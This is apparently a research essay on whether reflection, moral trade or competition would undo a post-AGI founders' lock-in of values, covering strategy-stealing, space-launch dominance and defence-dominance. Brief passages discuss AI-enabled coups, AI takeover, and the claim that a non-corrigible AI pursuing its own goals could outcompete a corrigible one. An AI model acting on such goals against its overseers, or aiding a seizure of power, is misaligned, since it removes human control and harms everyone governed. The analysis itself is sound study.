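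In the founders' world, that chance has passed. The founders already have AGI and the first expeditions have left, so any reflection now has to repair a loss that has happened. For that to work, the people in power must be willing to reflect, and they must not be steered towards a convenient answer. Their different starting values must also lead to compatible conclusions, and they must care enough to act while they still can.

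More time makes some of these conditions more likely to be met but has no effect on others. If there is a 1% chance each century that a ruling heir seriously considers repeal, one almost certainly will within a hundred thousand years. But if the heirs' values lead them to reject repeal whenever they consider it, having more chances to consider it won't help.

### Whether the powerful would reflect

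Someone can want things that happen to be good, such as less poverty, without wanting to do whatever is best. Only people who want to do whatever is best would change course on learning that something else was better, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that there are many of them. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. A founder could likewise ask her AI how to choose the best heir and never ask whether anyone should inherit political office.

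People might also dislike the conclusions they would reach through reflection. Suppose you suspect that after years of ethical reflection you would no longer see a reason to put your partner's interests above a stranger's. You would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. MacAskill and Moorhouse think arguments that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade them today. They compare presenting such arguments now to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

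Great wealth might make up for weak altruism, because each extra unit people spend on themselves satisfies them less. Suppose a founder's satisfaction from spending x on herself is ln x, and each unit she spends on other people adds one millionth. She will spend on herself until the next unit adds no more than that, which happens when x reaches a million. If she has a trillion, she will spend the remaining 99.9999% on other people, even though she barely cares about them.

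This holds only if she has no selfish desire that grows in the same way. If she also enjoys owning galaxies, and each unit she spends on them adds two millionths, she will keep half a million for ordinary comforts, spend everything else on galaxies and give nothing away. An extremely wealthy person therefore spends most of her wealth on whichever desire is hardest to satisfy. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this desire might be for more shrines to oneself, or for bigger art installations than a rival has.

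Today's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of the $800 billion their wealth would earn at a 5% return. This is weak evidence that wealth doesn't make people generous, and it is weaker still because billionaires reinvest most of what they earn. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that gifts may be 20–50% of what billionaires spend.

### Who steers the reflection

Dai objects that the phrase "long reflection" suggests people mainly need more time to think. He believes they have flaws that time alone won't fix: they are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad, they care a great deal about status, and flattery, hero worship or a plausible-sounding argument can easily mislead them. An heir whose advisers flatter him, for example, could reflect for a thousand years and end up more certain that he deserves to rule. Dai also expects these flaws to be hard to fix even with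 help from AI.

Even honest advisers would have to decide what to tell him first. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that everything we learn affects how we understand what we learn later, so someone who starts with Western philosophy may end up with different values from someone who starts with Eastern philosophy or world history. The commenter also credited much of society's moral progress to large numbers of people with different blind spots correcting one another. If copies of a single AI system do most of the thinking, they will probably share the same blind spots.

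It is also unclear what counts as improper influence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose essay on idealised values MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might call the novel brainwashing before reading it, but would call it insight afterwards. Distrusting every method that would have worked equally well for any message would also mean distrusting how people become attached to whatever town they grew up in, which we don't usually call brainwashing.

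Ord agrees that humanity would have to fix such flaws and regards this as part of the long reflection. He expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Dai worries that the process could go wrong early, or that people could end it too soon out of overconfidence, so he doesn't think humanity can be secure until its self-correction is largely complete. Ord's expectation seems reasonable for the world he has in mind, which is one without superintelligence. It is less reassuring after the AI transition, when persuasion and politics could move much faster.

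### Whether different people would reach the same answer

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence" for the outcome in which most people with power come to understand what makes the future good and are strongly motivated to pursue it. They think this is unlikely even under reasonably good conditions.

Nearly everyone today values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want would both start by curing diseases. With far greater technology, the first person might create minds in uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which the second might consider nearly worthless. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection so far to people walking ten metres from a shared starting point in slightly different directions. They are still close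 together, but after a hundred miles they will be far apart.

They also doubt that past moral change shows people converging on the truth. Anyone who grew up with modern values will see history as progress towards those values. Liberal values may have spread because certain countries won wars, or because those values suited industrial economies. If the second explanation is right, they might lose their advantage once human labour has no economic value. Outside pressure can also change sincere belief. In 1890, after years of pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

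Even if some past progress was real, its causes may not continue. Oppressed groups often won better treatment through protests and strikes, but the roughly 200 million chickens slaughtered each day can't organise. Digital minds designed to enjoy servitude wouldn't want to organise, and neither would subjects designed to like the founders' constitution.

The rest of the argument depends on whether moral realism is true. If it is, good reasoners might well discover the same moral facts. If it isn't, the accurate moral view for each person might be the one they would hold after ideal reflection, and we have little reason to expect everyone to reach the same view. Two people who both want to maximise pleasure would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which of countless unfamiliar experiences are best. If there were ten such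 questions, and two people had an independent 80% chance of agreeing on each, they would agree on all ten only about 11% of the time.

Carlsmith doubts that ideal reflection would give even one person a single answer. He imagines a version of himself, with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, that wants to fill the world with tiny mirror-like machines. The machines perform a computation that it can't explain to him and that probably isn't conscious. It insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It might have seen something that Carlsmith can't, or the process that made it might have given it alien values.

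To judge whether later reflection would undo early losses, we would need to know which kinds of reflection to trust. Carlsmith considers three standards. The first, such as full information, ignores the person's own attitudes, but a person could absorb all the facts in many ways and end up with different values. The second, the person's present attitudes, includes the attitudes that reflection should correct. The third, the person's ideal attitudes, is circular because the standard is supposed to identify which attitudes are ideal. Carlsmith concludes that our hypothetical selves have no authority over what we value unless we choose to give it to them. So two people could each reflect without any clear mistake and still never agree.

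These doubts are more serious for some losses than for others. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether humanity would reach at least half the value of the best feasible future, which they believe only a narrow range of futures would achieve. Repealing the monopoly on office requires much less agreement, because people with incompatible ideas of paradise could all conclude that a dozen people and their chosen heirs shouldn't rule everyone else. Reflection therefore looks like a better remedy for crude injustices than for subtle mistakes, such as filling a galaxy with the wrong kind of happy mind, although the subtle mistakes may lose more value.

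MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt the common view that humans would converge with each other but not with AI systems or aliens. They think shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to such a narrow target. They consider it more likely that either almost nobody converges or something about the world, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, leads many kinds of mind to that view. In the second case, AI systems that had taken over the world might eventually correct their own mistakes.

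### Acting on the conclusion in time

An heir could conclude that the constitution is unjust and keep it anyway. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong necessarily gives a person some motivation to avoid it. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a problem either way. If it does, those with the most to lose may avoid learning the moral truth, much as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity. If it doesn't, people may accept the truth and do nothing. The problem is probably worse if moral realism is true, because the correct morality could be very different from anything people now want.

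In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) give another reason for pessimism about human motives. They accept MacAskill's observation that people sometimes do good, but rarely do harm, for its own sake. However, they argue that harm is much easier to cause than benefit. A driver could kill many people in a crowd on any day, but could hardly ever save as many. People who favour themselves and those close to them will therefore often do great harm as a side effect of seeking smaller benefits. Persson and Savulescu doubt that concern for the distant future will prevail unless people become less partial, perhaps through biomedical enhancement.

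This objection is stronger for the settlement rule than for the monopoly on office. An heir could abolish the monopoly out of sympathy for people she meets every day. Giving up star systems for people in the distant future would require the impartial concern that Persson and Savulescu think is rare.

She would also have to act before it was too late. Suppose again that lock-in takes 9,000 years on average. Lock-in will come first about 53% of the time if reflection takes 10,000 years on average, and 99% of the time if reflection takes a million. AI could speed up the thinking, but heirs would still need time to accept the results. Competition might also decide the future before anyone had made a considered choice. A very long reflection therefore needs something to delay lock-in.

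### Trade without agreement

People who disagree about what is good can still give each other more of what they want. In a moral trade, at least one side bargains to make the world better by its own standards. For example, if Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Annie might agree to stop littering if Bob starts recycling. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely route to a mostly great future is through trades like this between a minority who find the correct moral view and everyone else.

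They imagine one group that wants a pleasant, familiar utopia in the Milky Way and another that wants as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe. To add invented numbers, suppose the founders' heirs control 90% of every galaxy we can reach and a minority controls the other 10%. The heirs place 99% of the future's value in the Milky Way and 1% in all other galaxies combined. The minority values all twenty billion galaxies equally. The table shows how much of its ideal future each side gets.

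| Arrangement | Heirs | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 90% | 10% |
| Heirs take the whole Milky Way, minority takes 11% of the rest | 99.9% | 11% |
| Heirs take the whole Milky Way, minority takes all the rest | 99% | almost 100% |

Both sides prefer either trade to none. The heirs would even give up every distant galaxy, because they see 99% of the value in the Milky Way and get only 90% without a trade. If the minority is right about what matters, the most generous trade raises the value of the future almost tenfold, even if nobody changes their mind.

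The heirs might still insist on the stingier trade, since it leaves them slightly better off. Under a common bargaining rule named after John Nash, the fairest deal is the one with the largest product of the two sides' gains. By that rule the minority should get all the distant galaxies (0.09 × 0.90 = 0.081, against about 0.001 for the stingier trade), but nothing forces the stronger side to follow it.

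The trade also depends on the two sides wanting different things. If the heirs also value every galaxy equally, perhaps as collector's items, one side can gain only what the other loses, and the minority stays at 10%. Two sides can sometimes satisfy their different views with the same resources, for example by creating people who are both blissful and wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would often work when each side wants as much as possible of one very specific thing. They note that people might strike better bargains before becoming extremely rich, because great wealth makes such desires more prominent.

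Threats could do more damage. Somebody who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture huge numbers of them unless those who do care hand over resources. Carrying out such threats would destroy value. Even if nobody carried them out, people with the correct moral view might lose most of their resources, since they may be less willing to make threats themselves. In draft work, MacAskill gives bad things such as suffering roughly four to ten times as much weight as good things. At a weight of ten, spending 1% of all resources on carrying out threats would reduce an otherwise perfect future to 89% of its potential value, and spending 9% would reduce it to 1%.

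Concentrated power is another obstacle, because the people who bargain may not include anyone who holds the correct view. If one person in a hundred would reach that view after reflection, a random group of twelve has an 11% chance of including such a person, compared with 99.8% for a random parliament of 600. The founders are not a random group, and their subjects may own nothing the founders want. Broader government would not guarantee a good outcome either, since a majority could ban things that only a minority values.

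MacAskill estimated in *What We Owe the Future* that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after encountering some of these arguments about convergence and trade, and later settled on 5–10%.

### The lock-in paradox

Reflection needs protection from anyone who might end it early. People have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox. According to passages from his book quoted in Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, these would include certain kinds of free speech, and perhaps international limits to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market.

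Rules for changing the law can be permanent while the law itself changes, so the paradox is not a contradiction. But it is hard to choose rules that don't favour particular answers. Persson and Savulescu point out that if the rules protect tolerance, intolerant movements can grow under that protection and eventually abolish it. If the rules instead allow people to suppress intolerant movements, somebody has to decide which movements count as intolerant. In *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review of MacAskill's book, Stein notes that openness is itself a controversial value that future generations may regret, though he still thinks it is the most prudent choice.

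The reader who worried about the order of learning suggested a different safeguard, staying close to the values of humanity in 2026. If nearly everyone later adopts values that people in 2026 would hate, a harmful ideology has probably taken over. But the same reader recognised that past civilisations that stayed close to their own values might have locked in the obedience of wives to their husbands.

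Hanson rejects the long reflection more completely. He doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far, so he doubts that it will in the future. He also thinks that a central power strong enough to promote a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could become the permanent ruler that MacAskill fears. Hanson suspects that many people like the idea of a long reflection because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose in open competition.

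Ord's account partly answers the first objection. The progress he wants to continue came from politics, religion and ordinary social life as well as from philosophers, so it could be real even if experts contributed little. But that progress happened among many rival societies, and a single world authority might remove some of the rivalry that made it possible.

Ord answers the second objection by saying that Hanson attacks a straw man, because neither Ord nor MacAskill has proposed banning all new technology until the reflection is over. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. This restriction is much smaller, but somebody would still have to stop every government, company and expedition that wanted to go ahead.

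The longer the reflection lasts, the more people have to trust whoever enforces it. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the enforcers seize permanent power for themselves, the risk is about 5% over five centuries and 63% over ten thousand years, which is far longer than any state has existed. To keep the risk below 10% for a million years, the yearly chance would have to be about one in ten million.

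## The case that competition decides the outcome

A long reflection works only if somebody can hold back the governments, companies and expeditions that won't wait for its results. If nobody can, the future may depend less on what people conclude than on which groups grow fastest and win the most territory. A society's founders could sincerely believe in its constitution and still lose to neighbours who care only about expansion.

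Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* distinguishes two ways in which values might stop changing. One is takeover, in which an immortal power with stable values conquers the world and forbids any departure from them. The other is selection, in which competition between many groups gradually makes the fittest values the most common, without anyone taking over. A takeover preserves whatever values the winner happened to hold, whereas selection leads to roughly the same values from many different starting points, so the founders' choices matter little unless they also help the founders compete.

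### How farming spread

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Elections and markets don't count if people set them up because they like the results. A compromise between powerful groups doesn't count either, even if none of them gets what it wanted most.

The paper's main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies could grow larger, and they tended to win when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, took up farming or died. Yet early farmers were worse fed and sicker than the people they replaced. The writer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake,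 because nobody chose it and Stone Age people had no way to make a decision for the whole world.

On the competitive view, the founders' constitution is like an oath by one band of foragers never to farm. If the band had taught its children to keep the oath, it might have held its valley for a few more centuries, but people today would live in much the same way.

### What selection needs

Selection among values requires that groups differ in what they value, that they pass their values on, and that those values affect how well the groups survive and grow. In passages that Hanson quotes from *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill says one culture can gain on others by conquering them, attracting immigrants, coping better with a new environment, or having more children.

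Small advantages are enough if they last. Suppose a rival's values let it grow faster than the founders' society by a fraction s per year. After t years, the ratio R of its resources to theirs is:

R(t) = R(0) × e^(st)

The table shows how long a rival starting with 0.1% of all resources would take to match the resources of founders who hold the other 99.9%.

| Rival's growth advantage per year | Time to draw level |
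|---|---|
| 1% | 690 years |
| 0.1% | 6,900 years |
| one in a million | 6.9 million years |
| one in a billion | 6.9 billion years |

An advantage of one in a million is too small for anyone to notice in a lifetime, but it would decide the outcome well within a billion years. This assumes that the competition never stops and that the founders leave the rival alone the whole time.

AI officials with perfectly stable goals wouldn't protect the founders from this. They would keep the founders' values from drifting, but similar officials would do the same for every rival, and selection works better on traits that are inherited exactly than on traits that change with each generation. But exact copying creates no new variants, so competition can only select among values that somebody held at the start.

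Hanson doubts that immortality would make values so stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, and their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever, but it decays as people keep changing what it does. Immortality also does not lead to a takeover. Until recently people thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria have always competed with one another.

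Modern life may make selection look weaker than it is. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions have probably reduced their growth. Constitutions and religions have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. Assadi gives two reasons why this may not continue. First, people now have far more than they need to survive, so they can be inefficient and still get by. If growth has a limit, though, population may eventually rise until most people live near subsistence again. Second, technology changes so fast that a practice can go out of date before it spreads. A growth advantage of 0.1% a year takes thousands of years to matter, and the industrial economy is only a few centuries old.

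If several groups are still competing when technology reaches maturity, selection would have enough time to take full effect. This complicates the case for permanence. People who expect lock-in count maturity as a source of stability because no new invention could then upset the regime.

### When the fittest values are worse

Competition could undo the loss caused by the founders' constitution. Suppose the monopoly on office gives the founders incompetent heirs, and this slows their growth by 0.1% a year. Free colonies that start with 0.1% of all resources would catch up after 6,900 years and soon be far ahead. If the constitution removes a tenth of each year's value until then, the loss over a billion years is less than a millionth of the total value.

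But it is equally possible that hereditary rule helps a society expand, perhaps because it avoids arguments about where to send the next expedition. The free colonies would then have to copy it or disappear. Selection might also remove things the founders had left alone, such as privacy and leisure.

Assadi describes how this might happen to digital minds, which could copy themselves and change their own design. Competition would favour those that concentrate better and are more committed to their work, whether because they enjoy it or because they are terrified of doing it badly. Just as whales lost their feet, these minds might lose any trait that no longer helped them compete. Bostrom has suggested that, in an extreme case, they might cease to be conscious. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he explored futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisations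 but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. He argued that under some conditions the only remedy would be a worldwide policy to change which traits succeed.

Settling space could have the same effect. Suppose two groups start out equal. One puts everything into expansion and grows by 2% a year, while the other spends a tenth of its surplus on music, parks and holidays and so grows by 1.8%. After a thousand years, the first group would be about seven times as large as the second. After ten thousand, it would be nearly 500 million times as large. Almost everything in the universe would then serve only further expansion.

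Assadi leaves open how bad such a future would be. Evolution and competition produced much of the present world, which contains many good things, and writers disagree about whether life in a highly competitive society of digital minds would be worth living. But there is no reason to expect that what succeeds in competition will be exactly what is good. If the best possible future is vastly better than a merely good one, even an approximate match could lose most of the value.

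If selection leads to the same place from any starting point, the founders' choices have almost no effect on whether such a loss occurs, however terrible it is. Their choices matter more if the competition stops early, because a thousand years of it might change what everyone wants. A government that ended the competition then would choose the future with values that competition had already altered.

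### Why AGI might make values irrelevant to success

Values have affected how well groups do partly because people acted on those values themselves. A religion that forbids lending at interest makes its merchants poorer, and one that encourages large families gains members. After the AI transition, AI systems would do most of the work of pursuing a group's goals. If engineers could align these systems equally well with any goal, the systems might follow much the same plan for every group, because a group needs energy, factories and defences first, whether it wants hereditary rule or universal happiness. The third requirement for selection would then fail, because a group's values would no longer affect how well it did.

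Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) states a version of this idea for a contest between people and AI systems that don't share their goals. It supposes that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of "flexible influence", which is influence they can later use for whatever they turn out to want. Christiano meant this as a premise for testing AI alignment proposals and didn't claim it was simply true.

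The name comes from a proof in game theory. In a symmetric game where an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy, so both players would be certain to win.

If the strategy-stealing assumption held exactly, every group would keep its share of influence. Founders who began with 90% of all resources would still have about 90% a million years later, and a free colony with 0.1% would stay at 0.1%. Competition would not reverse early losses, so they would be permanent even if no one took over the world.

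Patience is probably the most important of several exceptions, since a group that spends its wealth now will have less influence later. Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage for those who care most about the distant future, because once the impatient have spent their share, the remaining competitors are all patient and the contest is even again. Wei Dai, who also wrote the post on self-correction, replied that one such loss could be enormous. Suppose the free colonies spend half their fortune on comforts in the first decade and, after long reflection, wish they had saved it. They would have permanently lost half of what they could have used to make the future better.

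Many researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them and stay in control. Dai's other objection is that an AI that respects its owner's mistakes will do worse than one that pursues its own goal as efficiently as it can. People also can't copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano answered that he had broader instructions in mind, such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". The AI would judge which resources to acquire, and the owner would keep control of them. He agreed, though, that some people may hand their resources to an AI with other goals because it seems like a good idea at the time.

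Some values also restrict the methods a group can use. The founders promised to leave private life alone, so they can't search every home for plotters, as a less scrupulous regime could. Groups that want to keep biological people alive must spend resources on air, food and shelter, and their enemies can threaten those people. If simple goals are easier to build into an AI than complicated ones, groups with simple goals will have better AI sooner.

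By the formula above, a rival that starts with 0.1% of all resources would catch up within a billion years unless its growth advantage stayed below about seven parts in a billion per year. No argument about AI alignment is precise enough to show that the advantage would stay that small.

But Assadi cites arguments by Shulman and Christiano that groups with values that slow their growth could compete as hard as everyone else and begin to act on those values once they are safe. The music lovers could put off their concerts, grow at 2% a year and keep their half of the universe. This works only if they eventually become safe. In a contest that never ends, they would have to postpone the concerts for ever, and the result would be much the same as if their values had lost.

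### Who could stop the competition

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each end competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination between many governments, or a large advantage for defenders. If competition is bound to decide the future when none of them holds, one can calculate the least probability that this will happen:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

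If the three conditions have 50%, 60% and 50% chances of failing, each assuming the earlier ones have failed, the probability of an evolutionary future is 15%. These figures are invented. A 20% chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first would lower the result to 12%. Getting below 1% would require thinking each condition about 80% likely to hold even if the earlier ones failed (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%). The paper gives no estimate of its own, but concludes that dismissing an evolutionary future requires considerable confidence.

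The formula depends on competition always changing which values win. If the strategy-stealing assumption were nearly true, groups could compete for a very long time without much change in their shares. That would effectively be a fourth way to avoid an evolutionary future, and giving it any probability lowers the bound.

A world government could form by agreement or by conquest. Conquest would be easiest if one country's growth sped up much more than everyone else's. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take the United States or China from about 15% to, say, 95%. That would require a larger relative gain than Britain's. Britain's economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world, and the same gain would take a country from 15% to about 75%. Reaching 95% would require a gain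 of more than a hundredfold.

Whether a small lead becomes decisive depends on how growth accelerates. If two rivals' economies each double every year, the one that is six months ahead is always about 1.4 times as large. Suppose instead that AI improves itself ever faster, so that the leader's output is proportional to 1/(T − t) and would become infinite at date T, and that its rival follows the same path six months later. The leader is 10% larger than its rival five years before T, seven times as large one month before, and about 180 times as large one day before. But growth would stop at some physical limit, and the rival would reach the same limit six months later, so the leader would have only months to use its advantage.

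Hanson has long doubted that one AI could suddenly leave everyone else behind, an event often called "foom". He complains that MacAskill's book offers no other scenario in which one power could plausibly impose its values everywhere. In his later Forethought essay, MacAskill expects the same kind of accelerating growth to make one country or alliance far more powerful than all others, even if no small group gains such a lead. Assadi points out that many countries might speed up at nearly the same time, which would leave the balance of power roughly as it was.

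Economic size may not be enough for conquest either. North Korea has an economy about a twentieth the size of South Korea's but far more than a twentieth of its influence, because it has nuclear weapons and could shell Seoul. A country that learned to stop nuclear missiles before anyone else, though, might not need an economic lead.

**Coups.** Power can also become concentrated within a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about how a small group could use AI to seize power. One danger is that AI could reduce the number of people who have to keep the plot secret. Suppose each member of a plot has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. A plot that needs a thousand officers has about a 0.004% chance of staying secret, while one that needs only ten people, because machines that follow orders replace the officers, has about a 90% chance.

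A struggle for absolute power selects for certain kinds of people. MacAskill thinks that those who seek and win such power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. If someone like this wins, competition will have favoured ruthless values and then ended, making those values permanent because no gentler rival can replace them.

A world government might decay from within. Assadi cites Hanson's argument that legal systems, software and firms seem to rot as they age. With no rival to replace it, a world government might decay for a long time before it fell. Even if it lasted a million years before breaking up, its competing successors would have most of the Earth's habitable future.

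Governments might instead agree to stop competing in certain ways. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered fishing spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved to the next spot every day, and the fishers enforced the system themselves. States have also managed to limit the gases that damage the ozone layer by agreement.

Agreements about power are harder because they can change the balance of power between the parties. Suppose two countries both believe that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war over some land. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60% of the land. But the extra land would make it stronger, and its rival can't be sure it won't soon demand the rest. Assadi discusses possible solutions, such as large deposits that a country loses if it breaks its word, or robots that both sides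 build to enforce the treaty.

Jointly built machines would need careful checking. A programming contest in 2015 asked entrants to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads. The code had to look sound to expert judges but secretly allow cheating. The winning program changed how much data the inspection analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for destroying weapons it had kept.

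### Defence-dominance

If territory is much easier to hold than to take, a group can ignore its competitors and still keep what it has. For thousands of years, the sea protected the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands from farmers, without any need for a world government or a treaty. Assadi notes that some of the islanders still live in much the same way today.

Past protection of this kind has always been temporary. Ships eventually reached the Andamans, and attackers eventually found ways to overcome castles and trenches. MacAskill accepts this but thinks advanced technology could make defence-dominance last. His argument is strongest for a world at technological maturity, where no new weapons remain to be invented. But maturity would only preserve whatever balance between attack and defence existed at that point, and nobody knows which side that balance would favour.

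Defenders may have the advantage in space, because an attacking fleet has to cross light years and slow down at the end, while the defenders have the energy of a whole star. The first owners might then keep their star systems, so MacAskill compares several ways to share them out. If everyone keeps what they find, as under the founders' rule, most systems go to whoever is most powerful when the expeditions leave. If governments auction the systems, most go to whoever is richest. A mistake in the principles behind a principled plan could last as long as the ownership does, even if the plan seems fairer.

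Even settlers who want to keep everything they find have to arrive first, so selection would still affect the outcome. If two fleets leave at the same time for a galaxy a million light years away, one at 99% of the speed of light and the other at 99.9%, the faster fleet uses about 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram and arrives 9,100 years earlier. That is ample time to claim everything. Groups willing to use more of their resources for speed would win most of the territory, and defence-dominance would then let them keep it, so a single period of competition could fix the outcome permanently.

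### Who gets to space first

Starting such a race would take little energy compared with a star's output. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that launching probes towards every galaxy within reach would take about six hours of the sun's total output. A simple calculation shows why the figure is so low. A kilogram moving at 99% of the speed of light has about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy. Sending one to each of 200 billion stars in the Milky Way would take about 10²⁹ joules, which the sun gives off in about five minutes. Heavier craft, wasted energy and fuel for slowing down could raise the total to hours or days of the sun's output.

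Humanity uses about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year. At that rate, it would take almost 200 million years to use as much energy as the race requires. The race is therefore impossible today, but it would be easy for anyone who could surround the sun with enough solar collectors. Whoever builds industry in space first may have the best chance of doing that.

SpaceX is far ahead in getting material into orbit. It made more than 95% of American launches in 2024, according to figures from the space-news outlet Payload cited in *New PPI Report Warns that the U.S. Rocket Launch Market is Heading …* (Guenther, 2025). The space blog Behind the Black reports that SpaceX launched 168 times in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined, and carried more than 70% of all payload.

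The United States' lead in space launch may grow. In the 2026 Forethought podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)*, the two researchers discuss why SpaceX could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship, its largest rocket, is in service. They also consider whether the United States could then lock its rivals out of space. Rivals might respond by jamming or hacking satellites, firing lasers from the ground, or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the means for dominance but hold back from using them.

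A lead in launches could turn into a lead in industry. The episode lists scarce orbital positions, experience with robots in space, and material that nobody has to launch from Earth among the first-mover advantages. The last could become the most important. If factories in space built more factories from asteroids or the Moon, and their total output doubled every year, a country that started five years earlier would have 32 times its rival's output. Cheaper rockets alone would do little to help the rival catch up.

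However, today's figures concern satellites near the Earth, and controlling other stars would be far harder. Rivals also have time to respond. CSET's *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, says the cost of developing rockets makes it hard for new companies to enter the market, but that China has been willing to spend enough to create competitors to the American leaders. The investment firm a16z counted 14 organisations that launched more than one orbital rocket in 2025, six of them Chinese and four American.

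The law offers little protection against a rush for territory in space. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) notes that international agreements describe space as "the province of all mankind", but there is still no global system for managing traffic in orbit. When SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, the price made its owner, Elon Musk, the world's first dollar trillionaire. If governments ever auctioned star systems, fortunes this large could affect who owned those systems for billions of years.

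### Rivals from other stars

A regime that has defeated every human rival might still face alien ones. Hanson expects our civilisation to face competition from expanding aliens in roughly a billion years, so he thinks no power on Earth could freeze its values for ever. Assadi relays Finnveden's related point that the problem of competition would return each time civilisations from two planets met.

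How much this limits a loss depends on how long the future would otherwise be. Suppose the founders' constitution reduces each year's value by a tenth, and aliens end that constitution after a billion years. In a trillion-year future where every year counts equally, the loss is 0.01% of all value instead of 10%. But if civilisation was only going to last a billion years, the loss is still 10%, because the aliens arrive too late to reduce it.

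Aliens might not end the constitution. If defence is easy, meeting them would stop the founders' heirs from expanding further but leave everything behind the border as it was. If attack is easy, a regime that has banned change for a billion years could well lose to opponents who have spent that time competing. Conquest wouldn't necessarily correct the loss, because the conquerors might have worse values than the founders. The prospect of meeting aliens could also do harm much earlier, if it persuaded the regime to give up whatever didn't help it prepare for war.

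### Signs that power is concentrating or dispersing

The time followers take to catch up with the leader in AI is a useful measure of whether power is dispersing. It probably is if rivals match each new system within a few months and the leader gains no lasting advantage in that time. A constant six-month lag is a worse sign if growth is accelerating, because each month matters more.

The number of competitors can be misleading without their market shares. Economists often calculate an effective number of competitors by squaring each one's share, adding the squares and dividing one by the total. If SpaceX carries 70% of all payload, the effective number can't be much above two, even with 13 other organisations in the market. At 99%, it would be 1.02. CSET warns that a government has less bargaining power when its country's launches depend on one company, so a national lead can shift power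 from the state to a firm.

Some changes may be visible in advance. *Blind Spot Indicators for Space* (Abramson, Blanc and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, found that existing methods can anticipate changes in American and Chinese space activity and show where Chinese research is heading. Other signs would be agreements on who may own what in space, and tests in which interceptors stop a large missile attack, since such a defence could weaken nuclear deterrence.

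It would also help to know whether values still affect success once AI does most of the work. If firms or countries that avoid surveillance or ruthless methods steadily lose ground to those that don't, selection on values is still operating. If they keep their share, strategy-stealing looks more plausible, although a few decades of data could not reveal an advantage as small as one in a million per year.

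Measures of the balance of power between countries can fail to show how power is distributed within them. The United States and China might stay evenly matched in rockets, computing and output while a dozen people took control of each country, leaving twenty-four people with most of the world's power.

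## What history shows about lasting effects

History offers evidence on how long the effects of great events have lasted. Economists have measured how wars, forced labour and persecution still affect the places where they happened, and historians have debated for decades whether slavery would have ended without abolitionists. But no government has ever had AI officials, so this evidence doesn't directly test whether the founders could keep their constitution in force for a billion years.

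### Cities that recovered from bombing

People who expect fading can point to the bombing of Japan in the Second World War. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), the economists Davis and Weinstein studied 303 Japanese cities. They treated the logarithm of a city's share of the national population, s, as the sum of a fixed level Ω for that city and a disturbance ε:

s(t) = Ω + ε(t), where ε(t + 1) = ρε(t) + new shocks

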